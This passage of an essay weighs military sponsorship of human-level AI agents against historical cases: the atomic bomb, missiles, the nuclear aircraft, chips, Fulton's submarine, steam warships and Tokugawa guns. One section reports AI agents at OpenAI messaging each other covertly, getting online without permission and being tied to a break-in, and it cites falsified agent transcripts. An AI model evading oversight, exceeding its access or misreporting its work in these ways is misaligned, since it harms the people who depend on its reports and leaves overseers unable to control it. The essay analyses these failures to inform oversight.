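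Critics of the US Navy often cite the X-47B, an experimental uncrewed jet. In 2013 it took off from and landed on an aircraft carrier, among the hardest things naval pilots do, and in 2015 it refuelled in the air. Many people expected the Navy to follow it with an uncrewed aircraft that could attack defended targets. In 2016 the Pentagon changed the follow-on programme to produce a tanker, the MQ-25, whose main job is to refuel crewed fighters. The Navy had seen the X-47B work but ended up with an aircraft that helps pilots instead of competing with them, which looks like officers protecting careers.

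The case is weaker than it looks. The X-47B was a demonstrator that never fired a weapon, and after its first carrier landings it abandoned another attempt the same day because of a fault in a navigation computer. Landing on a deck is also a much narrower task than deciding what to bomb. The Navy needed tankers, because its fighters were spending many of their flights refuelling other fighters. Civilian officials in the Pentagon also helped make the decision, so it is poor evidence of what naval officers alone wanted.

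Pilots also keep the central job in later programmes. The US Air Force is developing uncrewed combat aircraft, two of which first flew in 2025, but it plans to send them into battle alongside piloted fighters. In 2026 the Navy picked Boeing to build its next fighter, the F/A-XX, which it has planned as a crewed aircraft. Boeing also won $552 million for uncrewed refuelling aircraft. Both awards appear in headlines on the page of Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Pilots may have protected their role, or planners may want a person near the decision to fire until the machines have proved reliable.

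A service can also be late with drones because its contracts take years, even if every officer wants them. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, and Military Times describes the command as a remedy for a buying system that can't keep pace with technology. But Hegseth wanted the command to have "service-like authorities", which suggests he didn't trust the Army, Navy and Air Force to move fast enough by themselves.

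His staff seem to understand the career problem. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a memo of 30 November set a deadline of 4 December for instructing the services on career fields for robotics. An officer who can be promoted for running robots has less reason to oppose them. The services would also keep most of the purchasing money under the arrangement that the law firm Greenberg Traurig expects in *Pentagon Seeks To Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* (2026), which fits autonomous systems into the existing services. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that the command may have more trouble in Congress than with the services.

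So far the dispute has mostly concerned machines that would not change the command structure. A human-level agent would also threaten the jobs of colonels and generals, as in the invented air force, and they have much more power to obstruct than pilots do. Offering them new posts in robotics would not help much, because an agent that could do a general's work could probably supervise robots too.

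The officers who work with the agents every day will be among the first to notice disobedience, but they also stand to lose their jobs to the agents. A ruler may therefore dismiss an accurate warning as self-interest. If he replaces the officers who complain with enthusiasts, he will hear fewer warnings and become more confident in the agents, even though they are no more obedient.

### Whether he would see the danger in time

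Several things could make a ruler who wanted agents start to fear them. His agents might ignore an order to stop during an exercise, or obey somebody who had no authority over them. Inspectors might find that the agents were secretly loyal to the company that built them. Agents in his regular army might start cooperating with agents in the guard force he kept to watch that army. The overthrow of another ruler by his own agents would probably alarm him most.

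OpenAI's experience suggests that early signs of losing control are easy to miss. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for one another and getting online without permission. On 4 July, heavy agent activity caused an outage. Security staff repaired the system and let the tests resume because the leaders handling the incident did not know about the messages or their significance. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken in. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day, about eight weeks after the first observation. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face already had.

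A ruler would usually be worse placed than OpenAI to control these systems. OpenAI employs some of the world's leading specialists in them, while a ruler is further from the machines and his subordinates may be afraid to bring him bad news. Even in the United States, the military's supervision has gaps. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, and officials on three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project once it was in use. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the Pentagon office that helps teach these guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

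The agents' own records may also be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. A ruler who judged his agents by their reports would be relying on the systems he was trying to check.

A ruler does have some advantages. OpenAI published its findings, so every government can learn from a failure in which no ruler lost power. The first failures also happened while people could still shut the systems down. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible, paused some of its training and called the incident a "warning shot". A ruler could look for warning signs by running exercises in which agents received impossible orders, or orders from an officer with no authority over them. These exercises could reveal bad behaviour, but they could not prove that the agents would behave well in a crisis. He would need to run them while he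 still had enough officers to do the agents' work, because otherwise he could not do without the agents if they failed.

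## When military sponsorship sped up a technology and when it did not

A ruler who believes he could control human-level agents still has to get them built, and money may not be enough. The race argument depends on the assumption that a state can speed up a technology it badly wants. During the Second World War, the United States and Germany both paid physicists to study uranium, but only the United States built a bomb. In the 1950s, the US Air Force put a long-range missile into service about five years after deciding that it needed one urgently. Over much the same period, the US government spent about $1 billion on a nuclear-powered aircraft that never flew. Comparing such programmes in pairs helps to explain when sponsorship speeds up a technology.

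### The American bomb and the German uranium project

Both countries started from the same discovery. In 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found that they could split uranium atoms by bombarding them with neutrons. The economist Vernon Ruttan writes in *Is War Necessary for Economic Growth?* (2006) that physicists in Europe and the United States saw immediately that this might lead to a weapon more powerful than any in existence.

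Germany moved first, when its army took charge of uranium research in September 1939. After Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb, the US government's first grant for uranium research was $6,000.

This changed when two refugee physicists in Birmingham, England, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, estimated in March 1940 that an atomic bomb might need only about a pound of uranium-235, the rare form of the metal that splits most readily. Their figure was far too low, but it suggested that a bomb could fit in an aircraft. A British committee reported in 1941 that a bomb might be ready in time to affect the war. Roosevelt then backed a much larger effort, and in June 1942 the US Army's engineers set up what became the Manhattan Project.

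The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. Most of that paid for factories to produce uranium-235 and plutonium, and the army built several kinds of plant at once because nobody knew which would work. Its managers also dropped approaches that failed. In July 1944 the Los Alamos laboratory abandoned its first design for a plutonium bomb, which would have gone off too early, and reorganised its staff around another, which they tested successfully a year later.

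The German army made the opposite choice in early 1942. Its offensive against the Soviet Union had stalled, and it was reviewing its research to see what could help in the current war. The physicists couldn't promise a bomb for years, so the army handed most of the project to a civilian research council. The basic physics was not the obstacle. An army report of February 1942 estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive material, which was closer to the truth than Frisch and Peierls's pound. That June the armaments minister, Albert Speer, met Werner Heisenberg and other physicists, and he later recalled his surprise at how little money they wanted.

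By a common estimate, Germany spent about 8 million marks on uranium research, roughly a thousandth of what the United States spent. Its last experimental reactor, in a cellar at Haigerloch in 1945, never sustained a chain reaction.

Historians still argue about whether Heisenberg wanted to build a bomb, but the army's decision made sense even if he did. An officer who expects the war to end within two years has little use for a weapon that will take four years to build. He also has little to fear from an enemy's bomb if he thinks the enemy can't finish one either. American officials expected a longer war and believed Germany was ahead.

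The German army was willing to fund expensive science. It spent something like 2 billion marks on the V-2 rocket, while Germany put off building an atomic bomb. *America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) describes how the US wartime research office instead put the atomic bomb ahead of advanced rockets, which it regarded as weapons for future wars.

The United States started the Manhattan Project because it feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was far from building one, but the project continued. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left Los Alamos soon afterwards, but almost everyone else stayed. A state that starts sponsoring human-level agents because of a rival might also continue after the rival drops out.

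### Missiles and the nuclear aircraft

The US Air Force was slow to want long-range missiles. American air commanders cancelled an early project in 1947 to save money, and work resumed on a small scale in 1951. At that time a missile would have had to carry a heavy atomic bomb across an ocean and land within 1,500 feet of its target.

Hydrogen bombs made missiles much easier to develop because the bombs were becoming light enough for a missile to carry and had a far larger blast. In February 1954 a committee under the mathematician John von Neumann advised the Air Force that a missile could now miss by two or three miles and still destroy its target, and recommended a crash programme. Annual spending rose from about $14 million in the 1954 fiscal year to more than $1 billion three years later. The Air Force put one general, Bernard Schriever, in charge and ordered a second missile, Titan,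 in case the first, Atlas, failed. Atlas entered service in 1959.

The nuclear aircraft had a head start of several years. Work began in 1946, when the Air Force hoped for a bomber that could stay up for days without refuelling. A reactor would heat the air in the jet engines, so the bomber would need almost no ordinary fuel. Parts of the idea worked. In 1956 engineers in Idaho ran jet engines on heat from a reactor. The Air Force also made 47 flights between 1955 and 1957 in a bomber carrying a working reactor, although the reactor did not power the aircraft. The crew sat in a shielded compartment that weighed about 12 tons.

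Engineers never made the reactor shielding light enough for a useful nuclear-powered bomber. Meanwhile the case for the aircraft weakened because missiles could reach the Soviet Union in half an hour and tankers could refuel ordinary bombers in the air. Supporters in Congress kept the programme going, partly by pointing to the Soviet Union. In December 1958 a trade magazine falsely reported that the Soviets were already flying a nuclear-powered bomber. President Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961 and told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still a remote prospect.

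The US Navy succeeded with much the same science because a submarine can carry a heavy shield. Its first nuclear submarine went to sea in 1955. Ruttan traces an early American nuclear power station, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, directly to the Navy's 1950 decision to develop a submarine reactor. All three programmes could draw on money and fear of the Soviet Union. The nuclear aircraft differed from the other two because it had a weight problem that nobody knew how to solve.

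### Integrated circuits and VHSIC

An integrated circuit puts many electronic parts on one small piece of semiconductor. Jack Kilby built a crude one at Texas Instruments in 1958, and Robert Noyce's company, Fairchild Semiconductor, soon found a way to make them without wiring the parts together by hand. Neither company did this work under a military contract. The armed services also wanted smaller electronics, but the Army backed small stackable modules and the Air Force funded a scheme called molecular electronics. Neither approach became the industry standard.

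The government helped by buying integrated circuits after companies had invented them. In 1962 the designers of an improved Minuteman missile chose them for its guidance computer, and MIT engineers chose them for the computer that would steer the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. Apollo was a civilian programme, though the United States started it to beat the Soviet Union. Both computers had to be small, light and very reliable, and both buyers could pay far more than a radio maker could.

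On the figures usually cited, the government bought practically every integrated circuit made in the United States in 1962, at an average price of about $50. By 1968 the price was $2.33, and other customers bought 63 per cent. Annual sales had grown from about $4 million to $312 million, so output had risen from about 80,000 circuits to more than 130 million. The price fell by about a quarter each time annual output doubled. Lower prices caused some of the growth by attracting new buyers, but companies would have had few customers at $50 without the early government orders. Government orders from 1962 to 1968 totalled about $400 million, a fifth of the cost of the Manhattan Project, and less than that after adjusting for inflation.

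By the late 1970s the government accounted for only around a tenth of the chip market. The newest chips went into civilian computers, while weapons often carried older ones. In 1980 the Pentagon started the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits (VHSIC) programme to develop advanced chips for its own needs and so offset the Soviet Union's larger forces. It planned to spend about $200 million, but by 1990 the cost was close to $1 billion.

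VHSIC's contractors produced advanced chips, but civilian manufacturers had made similar progress by then, and weapons designers were slow to adopt the new chips. Export controls limited what the contractors could sell or share, and some leading commercial chipmakers did not take part. The programme's most lasting product was VHDL, a language for describing circuits. It became a public standard in 1987, and engineers outside the military still use it.

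### What made the difference

| Programme | Did the sponsor fear a rival? | Was the science understood? | Was there a civilian market? | Could someone cancel it? | Did secrecy or military rules cut it off? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1945 | Yes, Germany | Mostly | No | Yes, and managers dropped failed designs | Yes, but it hired many of the leading experts | Bomb in 1945 |
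| German uranium project, 1939–1945 | Little fear of a bomb in time for this war | In outline | No | Yes, and the army gave it up in 1942 | Yes, and many physicists had fled | No bomb or working reactor |
| Ballistic missiles, 1954–1959 | Yes, the Soviet Union | Mostly, once warheads were lighter | Not at first | Yes, as in 1947 | Partly, though many companies took part | Atlas in service in 1959 |
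| Nuclear aircraft, 1946–1961 | Yes, partly because of a false report | Reactor yes, light shielding no | No | Yes, but it took 15 years | Yes | No nuclear-powered flight |
| Integrated circuits, 1962–1968 | Yes, the Soviet Union | Yes | Small, then fast-growing | Yes, buyers could change suppliers | Very little | Much cheaper circuits |
| VHSIC, 1980–1990 | Yes, the Soviet Union | Yes | Large, but mostly separate | Yes, but it ran over budget | Yes, especially export controls | Few chips in weapons, one lasting standard |

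Fear of a rival helps to explain why governments paid for these programmes, but it is a poor predictor of success. It was present in five of the six, and two of those five disappointed their sponsors. A civilian market was not always necessary, since the missile and the bomb succeeded without one. For VHSIC, the civilian market was a disadvantage because it let civilian companies move faster than the Pentagon's contractors.

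The state of the science matters more. By the time the bomb and the missile received the most money, the remaining problems were difficult, but engineers had several plausible ways to attack each of them. Engineers working on the nuclear aircraft did not have that range of options. Secrecy did less harm to the Manhattan Project than to VHSIC because the project had recruited much of the relevant talent.

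The six programmes were chosen for contrast, so they can't show how often sponsorship works. Ruttan claims more broadly that military demand was decisive for much of modern industry.

### Ruttan's argument and its critics

Ruttan examined aircraft, nuclear power, computers, semiconductors, the internet and space technology. He calls these general-purpose technologies, meaning they affect productivity across many industries. He argues that each would have reached commercial development much later without military research and purchasing. He gives most weight to purchasing because early orders let companies improve their products and cut costs by making them in quantity.

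Boeing's first jet airliner, the 707, is one of the better examples of military sponsorship speeding up a technology. In the late 1940s Boeing doubted that early sales would cover the cost of developing a jet airliner. That problem went away when Boeing won an Air Force contract for a jet tanker to refuel bombers. By 1953 the Army Signal Corps was paying for about half of the transistor development at Bell Laboratories, and it also subsidised factories. The armed services often insisted that a second company be able to supply the same part, which spread knowledge and helped new firms enter the semiconductor business.

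Reviewing Ruttan's book on the subject in *Review article*, the economist Jurgen Brauer (2007) accepts that military money had a large influence but doubts that progress depended on it. He points out that German airships had carried some 40,000 passengers by 1914, and that civilians had pursued flight before armies took an interest. He also asks why the government could not have funded computer networks through the National Science Foundation, a civilian agency. He thinks military buyers may have steered aircraft and computers towards designs that suited the military but were worse for everyone else, while secrecy held back other researchers.

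Brauer's best example is the launch of the early American satellites. The US Army put the first one into orbit in January 1958 with a rocket based on a missile. Six weeks later, another went up on Vanguard, a rocket developed from those used to study the weather. A naval laboratory ran Vanguard, so the military was still involved, but the United States could evidently reach space with a rocket that was not based on a weapon.

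His point about the National Science Foundation is weaker. The government could have given it the money, but Congress might not have voted to do so. Robert Higgs, an economist at the Independent Institute who opposes most government support for technology, concedes in *Higgs on Government Programs and Economic Growth* that the US government has historically raised its largest research sums for military purposes. Higgs thinks this makes the military side almost incidental to the economics. But it matters a great deal for predicting what states will do about AI, because fear of an enemy may persuade a legislature to pay for research that it would otherwise refuse to fund.

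Higgs also complains that Ruttan never works out whether the spending was worthwhile when military and commercial results are counted together. Ruttan admits that these technologies were "inordinately expensive" and that in most cases nobody has done the calculation. Brauer adds that military money paid for plenty of failures, citing the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1980s missile defence programme known as Star Wars, which had yet to produce a general-purpose technology.

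### Remembered successes

Higgs suspects that Ruttan chose his cases because he already knew the government had been important in them. This can mislead even a careful historian. Suppose there are 100 new technologies and one in ten will succeed. Armed forces sponsor 60 of them, but their money makes no difference to the outcome. They will still have sponsored about six of the ten successes, so anyone who studies only the successes will find military money behind most of them.

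The sponsors' own choices add to the problem. If they back technologies that already look promising, sponsored technologies will do better than the rest even if the money makes no difference. Integrated circuits are a mild example, because working ones existed before Minuteman's designers ordered any. Armed forces also take on projects that no company would, such as the nuclear aircraft, and some of those fail because they were bad ideas, which makes sponsorship look less effective than it is.

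Gross and Sampat reduce the first problem by starting with one sponsor's contracts instead of a list of famous inventions. The Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) paid American companies and universities to work on wartime problems such as radar, penicillin and, at first, the atomic bomb. Gross and Sampat collected all 2,254 of its contracts, worth more than $9 billion in 2022 prices, and identified 3,137 patented inventions that the OSRD had funded. At the height of the war, the government was paying for the research behind nearly one in eight US patents.

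They then divided the country into clusters, each covering one field of technology in one county. For each cluster, they compared the share of patents from 1941 to 1948 that OSRD had funded with the number of patents from 1930 to 1970. Clusters with large and small shares had followed similar trends before 1940 but diverged after the war. A doubling of OSRD's share was associated with 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970. By 1970 the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 per cent more patents a year than clusters with no OSRD patents.

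The increase was most striking in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, where MIT ran the main radar laboratory. Communications patents there rose nearly thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their old level when it ended, and by 1965 were more than ten times the pre-war figure. Across the country, new companies started in the funded places and others moved in, and the firms and inventors who had worked for OSRD did not account for most of the later growth.

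OSRD might have picked places and technologies that were about to boom anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that it chose projects for their immediate use in the war, with little thought for civilian demand, and the similar trends before 1940 support this. But their method measures the gap between clusters, so part of the gap could reflect inventors moving between counties. They also find that American patenting in OSRD's fields grew faster than foreign patenting after the war, which movement within the United States can't explain, though war damage abroad might explain some of it. Because they measure sponsorship by patents, contracts that produced nothing patentable hardly count.

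Military research could also harm civilian research by hiring the engineers whom companies need. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) tested this with data on industries in OECD countries, most of which are rich, and on individual French firms. Governments may give money to industries that are already growing, so simply comparing industries that receive more and less funding would mislead. Moretti and colleagues therefore used the part of each industry's government funding that they could predict from changes in defence research. If a country increases military research after an attack, for example, its aircraft industry will receive more money whether or not aircraft research has become more promising.

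A 10 per cent increase in government-funded research in an industry is estimated to lead to roughly 5 per cent more research paid for by companies. This extra private research was also found to have raised productivity.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, found little sign that increases in US defence research led to lasting gains in business productivity. They examined the major changes in the research budgets of five US agencies since the Second World War, selected those that were hard to predict from other economic events, and followed the economy for up to 15 years after each one. When civilian budgets increased enough to raise the government's stock of research by 1 per cent, business productivity eventually rose by about 0.2 per cent.

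They suggest that secrecy may keep military discoveries from spreading, and that defence budgets pay mostly for product development rather than basic research. The gains may also take longer than 15 years to appear. Their estimates for defence are very imprecise, so they don't prove that the effect is zero. Like Moretti and colleagues, they find that companies spend more on research after defence funding rises, but they also find that this increase later reverses. The line between civilian and military spending is also blurred. NASA accounts for the largest part of their civilian increases, so the same chips would count as civilian if bought for Apollo and military if bought for Minuteman.

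These three studies measure how military research affects inventors, companies and the economy. None of them measures whether the military got its weapons sooner. VHSIC's contractors, for example, could have filed many patents while the Air Force was still waiting for its chips. The studies do suggest that military money can build up an industry for decades, especially when the sponsor pays many outside organisations and lets the results spread.

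### Human-level agents

The commission that advised Congress in 2024 to copy the Manhattan Project assumed that a similar effort could work for AI. The first condition, fear of a rival, is already largely met in Washington. But fear can also keep a failing project going, as it did with the nuclear aircraft.

In 1942, physicists could estimate how much uranium a bomb needed, and officials could turn that estimate into orders for factories. Nobody can do the same for a human-level agent. Developers know that more computing power tends to make their models better, which gives a sponsor a rough guide to what its money will buy. But researchers disagree about whether larger and more refined versions of today's models will be enough, and they have no agreed design for an agent that is both capable and obedient. A state could pay for several approaches at once, as the US Army did with its uranium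 plants. It would have more trouble recognising success, because a test explosion can show that a bomb works, while an agent that passes every test may still disobey in a war.

The biggest practical difference between AI and the atomic bomb is probably AI's civilian market. The bomb had one possible customer, whereas companies and households pay for AI that writes software, answers questions and does office work, and frontier developers built their leading models largely for them. In 2006 Ruttan predicted that neither military spending nor private companies would be an important source of new general-purpose technologies over the next several decades. The later stages of AI's development, at least, count against his view of companies. He could fairly reply that public money, including funding from the Pentagon's research agency since the early 1960s, supported the field for decades before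 it made money.

A defence ministry that wants human-level agents is therefore closer to the Pentagon of 1980 than to the Pentagon of 1962. If it ordered custom models from people who couldn't discuss the work, civilian companies might release something better before the models were delivered. It would probably do better to buy what companies already make and pay for the changes that only an army needs, such as resistance to enemy interference. State money could still speed up some of the work, but it would be one source of demand among many. If the state refused to pay, development would slow much less than work on the atomic bomb would have in 1942.

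The market also makes cancellation less effective. Kennedy could end the nuclear aircraft with one decision because nobody else wanted it. If a president cancelled a military AI agent, its maker could keep developing the civilian version and sell it to anyone the law allowed. To stop development, the president would have to block the technology as well as withdraw military sponsorship.

Secrecy would be harder to maintain for advanced AI than it was at Los Alamos, because AI researchers work for competing companies in several countries and one government could not hire most of them. It might also give less protection. Soviet spies obtained details of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and extract plutonium, and did not test its own bomb until 1949. A spy who copied a finished AI agent would need only enough suitable computers to run it.

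The Manhattan Project produced a weapon that could not act on its own. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had no reason to fear that the bomb would take his job or carry out its own mission. A human-level AI agent could take a commander's job if it worked as intended, or carry out its own mission if it failed. If sponsorship improves an agent's abilities faster than its obedience, it may weaken the sponsor's position.

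In this respect, the nuclear aircraft may be a better comparison than the bomb. Its engineers got a reactor to run a jet engine, but they couldn't protect the crew without making the aircraft too heavy. The sponsor of a human-level agent might similarly get one that can plan a campaign, but only with safeguards that slow it so much that officers could plan as quickly themselves. The Air Force never flew a crew without shielding, because its engineers could calculate the radiation dose. Nobody can yet calculate the risk from an agent without safeguards, so a general who needs plans quickly might decide to use one anyway.

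## When those in power held a weapon back

Germany put off building an atomic bomb, and the United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft, because neither expected a useful weapon in time. A government might also reject a weapon it expects to work if the weapon would help its weaker rivals more than itself. Possible examples are Britain's treatment of the submarine and the steam warship, Japan's restrictions on guns, and the American decision to give up germ weapons.

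### Fulton's offer to Britain

In 1800 the American engineer Robert Fulton launched a small submarine, the Nautilus, in France. He also designed explosive charges to sink ships from below. He called them torpedoes, but they were closer to modern mines. Napoleon turned him down and reportedly called him a swindler.

The Admiralty, which directed the Royal Navy, took Fulton more seriously. In June 1803 it secretly warned its commanders that he had stayed under water for seven hours and that ships in the port of London were at risk. Parsons (1922), in *Robert Fulton and the Submarine*, prints Fulton's account of a later visit from a British agent, who came to Paris and told him that ministers wanted to use his submarine against the French. Fulton replied that there must be some mistake, because it was not in Britain's interest to introduce such a vessel. The agent conceded that this might be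 true, but said ministers wanted to know what Fulton had invented and wanted him "out of France and in England".

Fulton reached London in the spring of 1804, when Napoleon was gathering an army at Boulogne to invade. In June five experts reported on his submarine. They accepted that it could be built but thought it had no useful application, and Fulton complained that they had not asked for the details. The prime minister, William Pitt, gave him a contract anyway, for attacks with the mines. It paid £200 a month and half the value of any ships he destroyed, plus £40,000 if the weapons proved practical. Fulton promised to keep his plans from everyone else for 14 years. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Catamaran Expeditions* (1944), Pitt supported him against the Admiralty's opposition.

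The mines failed against the French ships at Boulogne. But on 15 October 1805, Fulton used 180 pounds of powder to blow up a 200-ton brig, the Dorothea, in front of a crowd of naval officers. One of them had said twenty minutes earlier that he would feel safe above such a charge. Six days later Nelson defeated the French and Spanish fleets at Trafalgar, and the danger of invasion receded. Pitt died in January 1806. That May his successors told Fulton that they would have nothing to do with the submarine, and in August arbitrators rejected his claim to the £40,000.

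### What St Vincent is supposed to have said

Admiral Lord St Vincent supposedly called Pitt "the greatest fool that ever existed" for encouraging a kind of warfare that those who commanded the seas did not want and that could take that command from them. Writers often quote this as the Navy's considered view. It comes from a footnote in Fulton's pamphlet *Torpedo War, and Submarine Explosions*, published in New York in 1810. Fulton wrote that St Vincent made the remark at their first meeting, after hearing about the Dorothea.

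If so, the conversation took place after the middle of October 1805. Lloyd's *The Torpedo* dates the remark to 1804, and some accounts make St Vincent First Lord of the Admiralty, the minister in charge of the Navy, at the time. But the naval historian Roger Knight records in *The Battle for Control of the Royal Navy 1801-1835* that St Vincent left that office in 1804. He was therefore criticising a policy others had already carried out, and had no power to suppress anything.

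Fulton also had a reason to embellish the story. He wrote the pamphlet to persuade Congress to adopt his mines, and a British admiral's alarm would help his case. He had made much the same argument in Paris in 1803. St Vincent could easily have thought of it too, but the evidence that he did is Fulton's own memory of a private conversation.

Pitt had considered the same question and reached a different answer. According to Fulton, Pitt said over breakfast in July 1804 that the weapons, as they existed then, would help whoever commanded the seas and do nothing for smaller navies. Pitt may have reasoned that only a dominant fleet could carry mines up to an enemy's harbour. Fulton agreed that only the dominant navy would benefit unless someone perfected the submarine, which he expected to take years.

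Ministers' refusal to pay Fulton to shelve his invention is better evidence of their views than any of these remarks. In December 1805 he offered to let it lie dormant in return for £60,000 and £2,400 a year for life, with the pension to stop if he broke his word. Over 20 years, this would have cost £108,000, and he put the value of a first-rate battleship at £100,000. Ministers let him go home instead, although he had warned them that he would publish his plans. A government that believed his invention could end British command of the sea would surely have paid the price of one ship to suppress it. More likely, ministers doubted the weapons would work and, after Trafalgar, felt safe enough to take the risk.

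Britain had been willing to pay to get Fulton away from Napoleon, but its aim was to keep the weapon from a rival. That did not require Britain to give up the weapon itself, and Britain used it first.

The Royal Navy had no submarines until 1901, when France already had several. Most of that delay was due to the technology and had little to do with British policy. Fulton's crew had turned the Nautilus's propeller by hand, and no navy had a dependable submarine until engineers had better engines and electric batteries. Lloyd thinks the prophecy attributed to St Vincent nearly came true in 1917, when German submarines were sinking the ships that supplied Britain.

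### The memorandum against steam

An even better-known quotation concerns steam. Around 1828 the Colonial Office asked the Admiralty for a steamer to carry mail between Malta and the Ionian Islands. Lord Melville, the First Lord, is supposed to have refused on the grounds that steam was "calculated to strike a fatal blow to the naval supremacy of the Empire".

The earliest traceable version is in Sir John Briggs's *Naval Administrations 1827 to 1892*. Briggs had been a young clerk at the Admiralty in Melville's time. He dictated the book to his wife when he was old and losing his sight, and it came out in 1897, nearly 70 years after the supposed refusal. He offered the passage as "a brief summary" of Melville's minute. Later writers quoted his summary as Melville's own words, and the original minute is not known to survive.

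Briggs also wanted the public to see how badly governments had neglected the Navy, and he disliked Melville's administration in particular. Knight regards him as prejudiced but says his account still dominates comment on the period. Peter Hore disagrees with Briggs, arguing in *Lord Melville, the Admiralty and the Coming of Steam Navigation* (2000) that the Admiralty embraced modern technology.

The Navy's actions in those years support Hore. It launched a steamer, the Comet, in 1822, when Melville was already First Lord. In 1830, while he was still in office, naval steamers began carrying mail from England to Malta and Corfu, one of the Ionian Islands. The Admiralty was not suppressing steam, though it may well have refused an earlier request, perhaps because it had few steamers to spare.

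The Admiralty had good reasons to keep its sailing battleships. The paddle wheels of early steamers were easy to hit and took up space that a warship needed for guns, and the engines burned so much coal that long voyages were difficult. Some officers also disliked the dirt. Briggs recalled that Sir George Cockburn, the senior admiral on Melville's board, complained that he had not seen a clean deck since steamers came in.

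### Letting France go first

A document from 1858 is better evidence of the Navy's policy. In it, Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for the design of the Navy's ships, wrote that it was not in the interest of a country with so large a fleet to introduce changes that would force it to build a new and expensive class of warship, but that once a foreign power did so, Britain had to follow. France began building the Gloire, the first ocean-going ironclad, that year. Britain responded with HMS Warrior, which entered service in 1861. It was bigger and faster than the Gloire and had an iron hull, while the Gloire had armour fixed to a wooden hull.

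An example with invented numbers shows why waiting could make sense. Suppose Britain has 60 battleships and France has 40, and a new type of ship would make all of them useless. If Britain builds the new type first, it loses its 20-ship lead. If it waits, it keeps that lead until France builds one. If France then builds four a year, and Britain starts a year later but builds eight a year, Britain catches up one year after it starts and regains its 20-ship lead six years after it starts.

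The policy therefore depended on British shipyards being faster than French ones, and on France not starting a war in the year it was ahead. Britain also had to know what France was building, and to have done enough experiments to be ready to respond. The Navy had tested propellers against paddle wheels in the 1840s, well before it converted its battle fleet to steam. If Aschenbrenner is right about how soon a lead could become decisive, a state that tried the same approach with superintelligence would have no time to catch up.

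Britain also abandoned the policy when waiting was no longer worthwhile. In 1905 it began building HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with turbine engines and a main armament of only big guns, and the ship was in service by the end of 1906. It made every older battleship look outdated, and Britain owned more of those than anyone else. But the United States and Japan were already planning ships with similar guns, so holding back would have protected the old fleet for only a few more years.

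Walker wanted to protect an expensive fleet and a national lead. Nobody at the Admiralty thought an ironclad would help someone overthrow the government. The Navy's caution was therefore quite different from Emperor Francis's refusal of railways, and it is poor evidence for what a ruler would do about a machine he feared could remove him from power.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

Japan is a better place to look for that fear. Portuguese traders brought guns there in 1543, during a long civil war, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who was bringing the country under his control, ordered farmers to hand over their weapons, including guns, citing the danger of uprisings. Tokugawa Ieyasu won control after Hideyoshi's death and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1603, and his family ruled until 1868.

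Noel Perrin, an English professor at Dartmouth College, made the Tokugawa policy famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). In his account, the shogun's government brought the leading gunsmiths under its supervision from 1607 and allowed them to make guns only with its permission. It then ordered fewer and fewer guns, and Japan's warriors went back to the sword. Perrin, writing during the nuclear arms race, wanted to show that a country could give up an advanced weapon and still flourish in other ways.

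He gave several reasons for the change. A farmer with a few weeks' training could shoot a samurai, a member of the hereditary warrior class, who had practised with a sword since childhood. The samurai disliked guns, and they were powerful and far more numerous than the nobles of most European countries. Swords had a prestige that guns lacked, and many Japanese associated guns with foreigners and Christianity. Finally, Japan was hard to invade, so it could do without the best weapons.

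Historians of Japan have objected that the country never gave up guns. The great lords kept units of gunners, and the shogun's forces used guns to put down the Shimabara rebellion of 1637–38. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), David Howell describes villages full of guns, which farmers used to frighten or kill the boar and deer that ate their crops. Officials registered many of these guns and treated them as farm tools. In some areas farmers had more guns than the local samurai did.

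This criticism discredits Perrin's account of a return to the sword, but the shogun's government did have a more limited policy of controlling who made guns and what people used them for. It also restricted other sources of military power, limiting each lord to a single castle in 1615 and banning large ships in 1635. The ruling family had won power in a civil war, and these measures look more like an effort to stop another lord from doing the same than a rejection of a technology.

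The lack of a foreign enemy probably matters at least as much. After 1615 Japan had more than two centuries with hardly any large-scale fighting. China did not try to invade, and European powers were too far away to send an army. Lords with nobody to fight would have bought fewer guns even if the shogun had left the gunsmiths alone. Falling production is therefore weak evidence of suppression, because a ban and a long peace would both cause it. The peace also made restriction less risky, since a shogun could let his gunnery fall behind Europe's with little chance of defeat.

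Takashima Shuhan, an official in Nagasaki, studied Western gunnery. News of Britain's victories over China alarmed the Japanese government, and in 1841 it let him demonstrate Western guns and drill near the capital. The following year a rival official had him arrested on charges that included plotting rebellion. He stayed in custody until 1853, when American warships arrived and the government released him because it needed his knowledge. For about a decade, the government had wanted Western weapons for defense against foreigners but feared that disloyal subjects would use them. After 1853 it worried more about foreigners, and both the shogun and the lords bought modern weapons. Some of the lords used theirs to overthrow the shogun in 1868.

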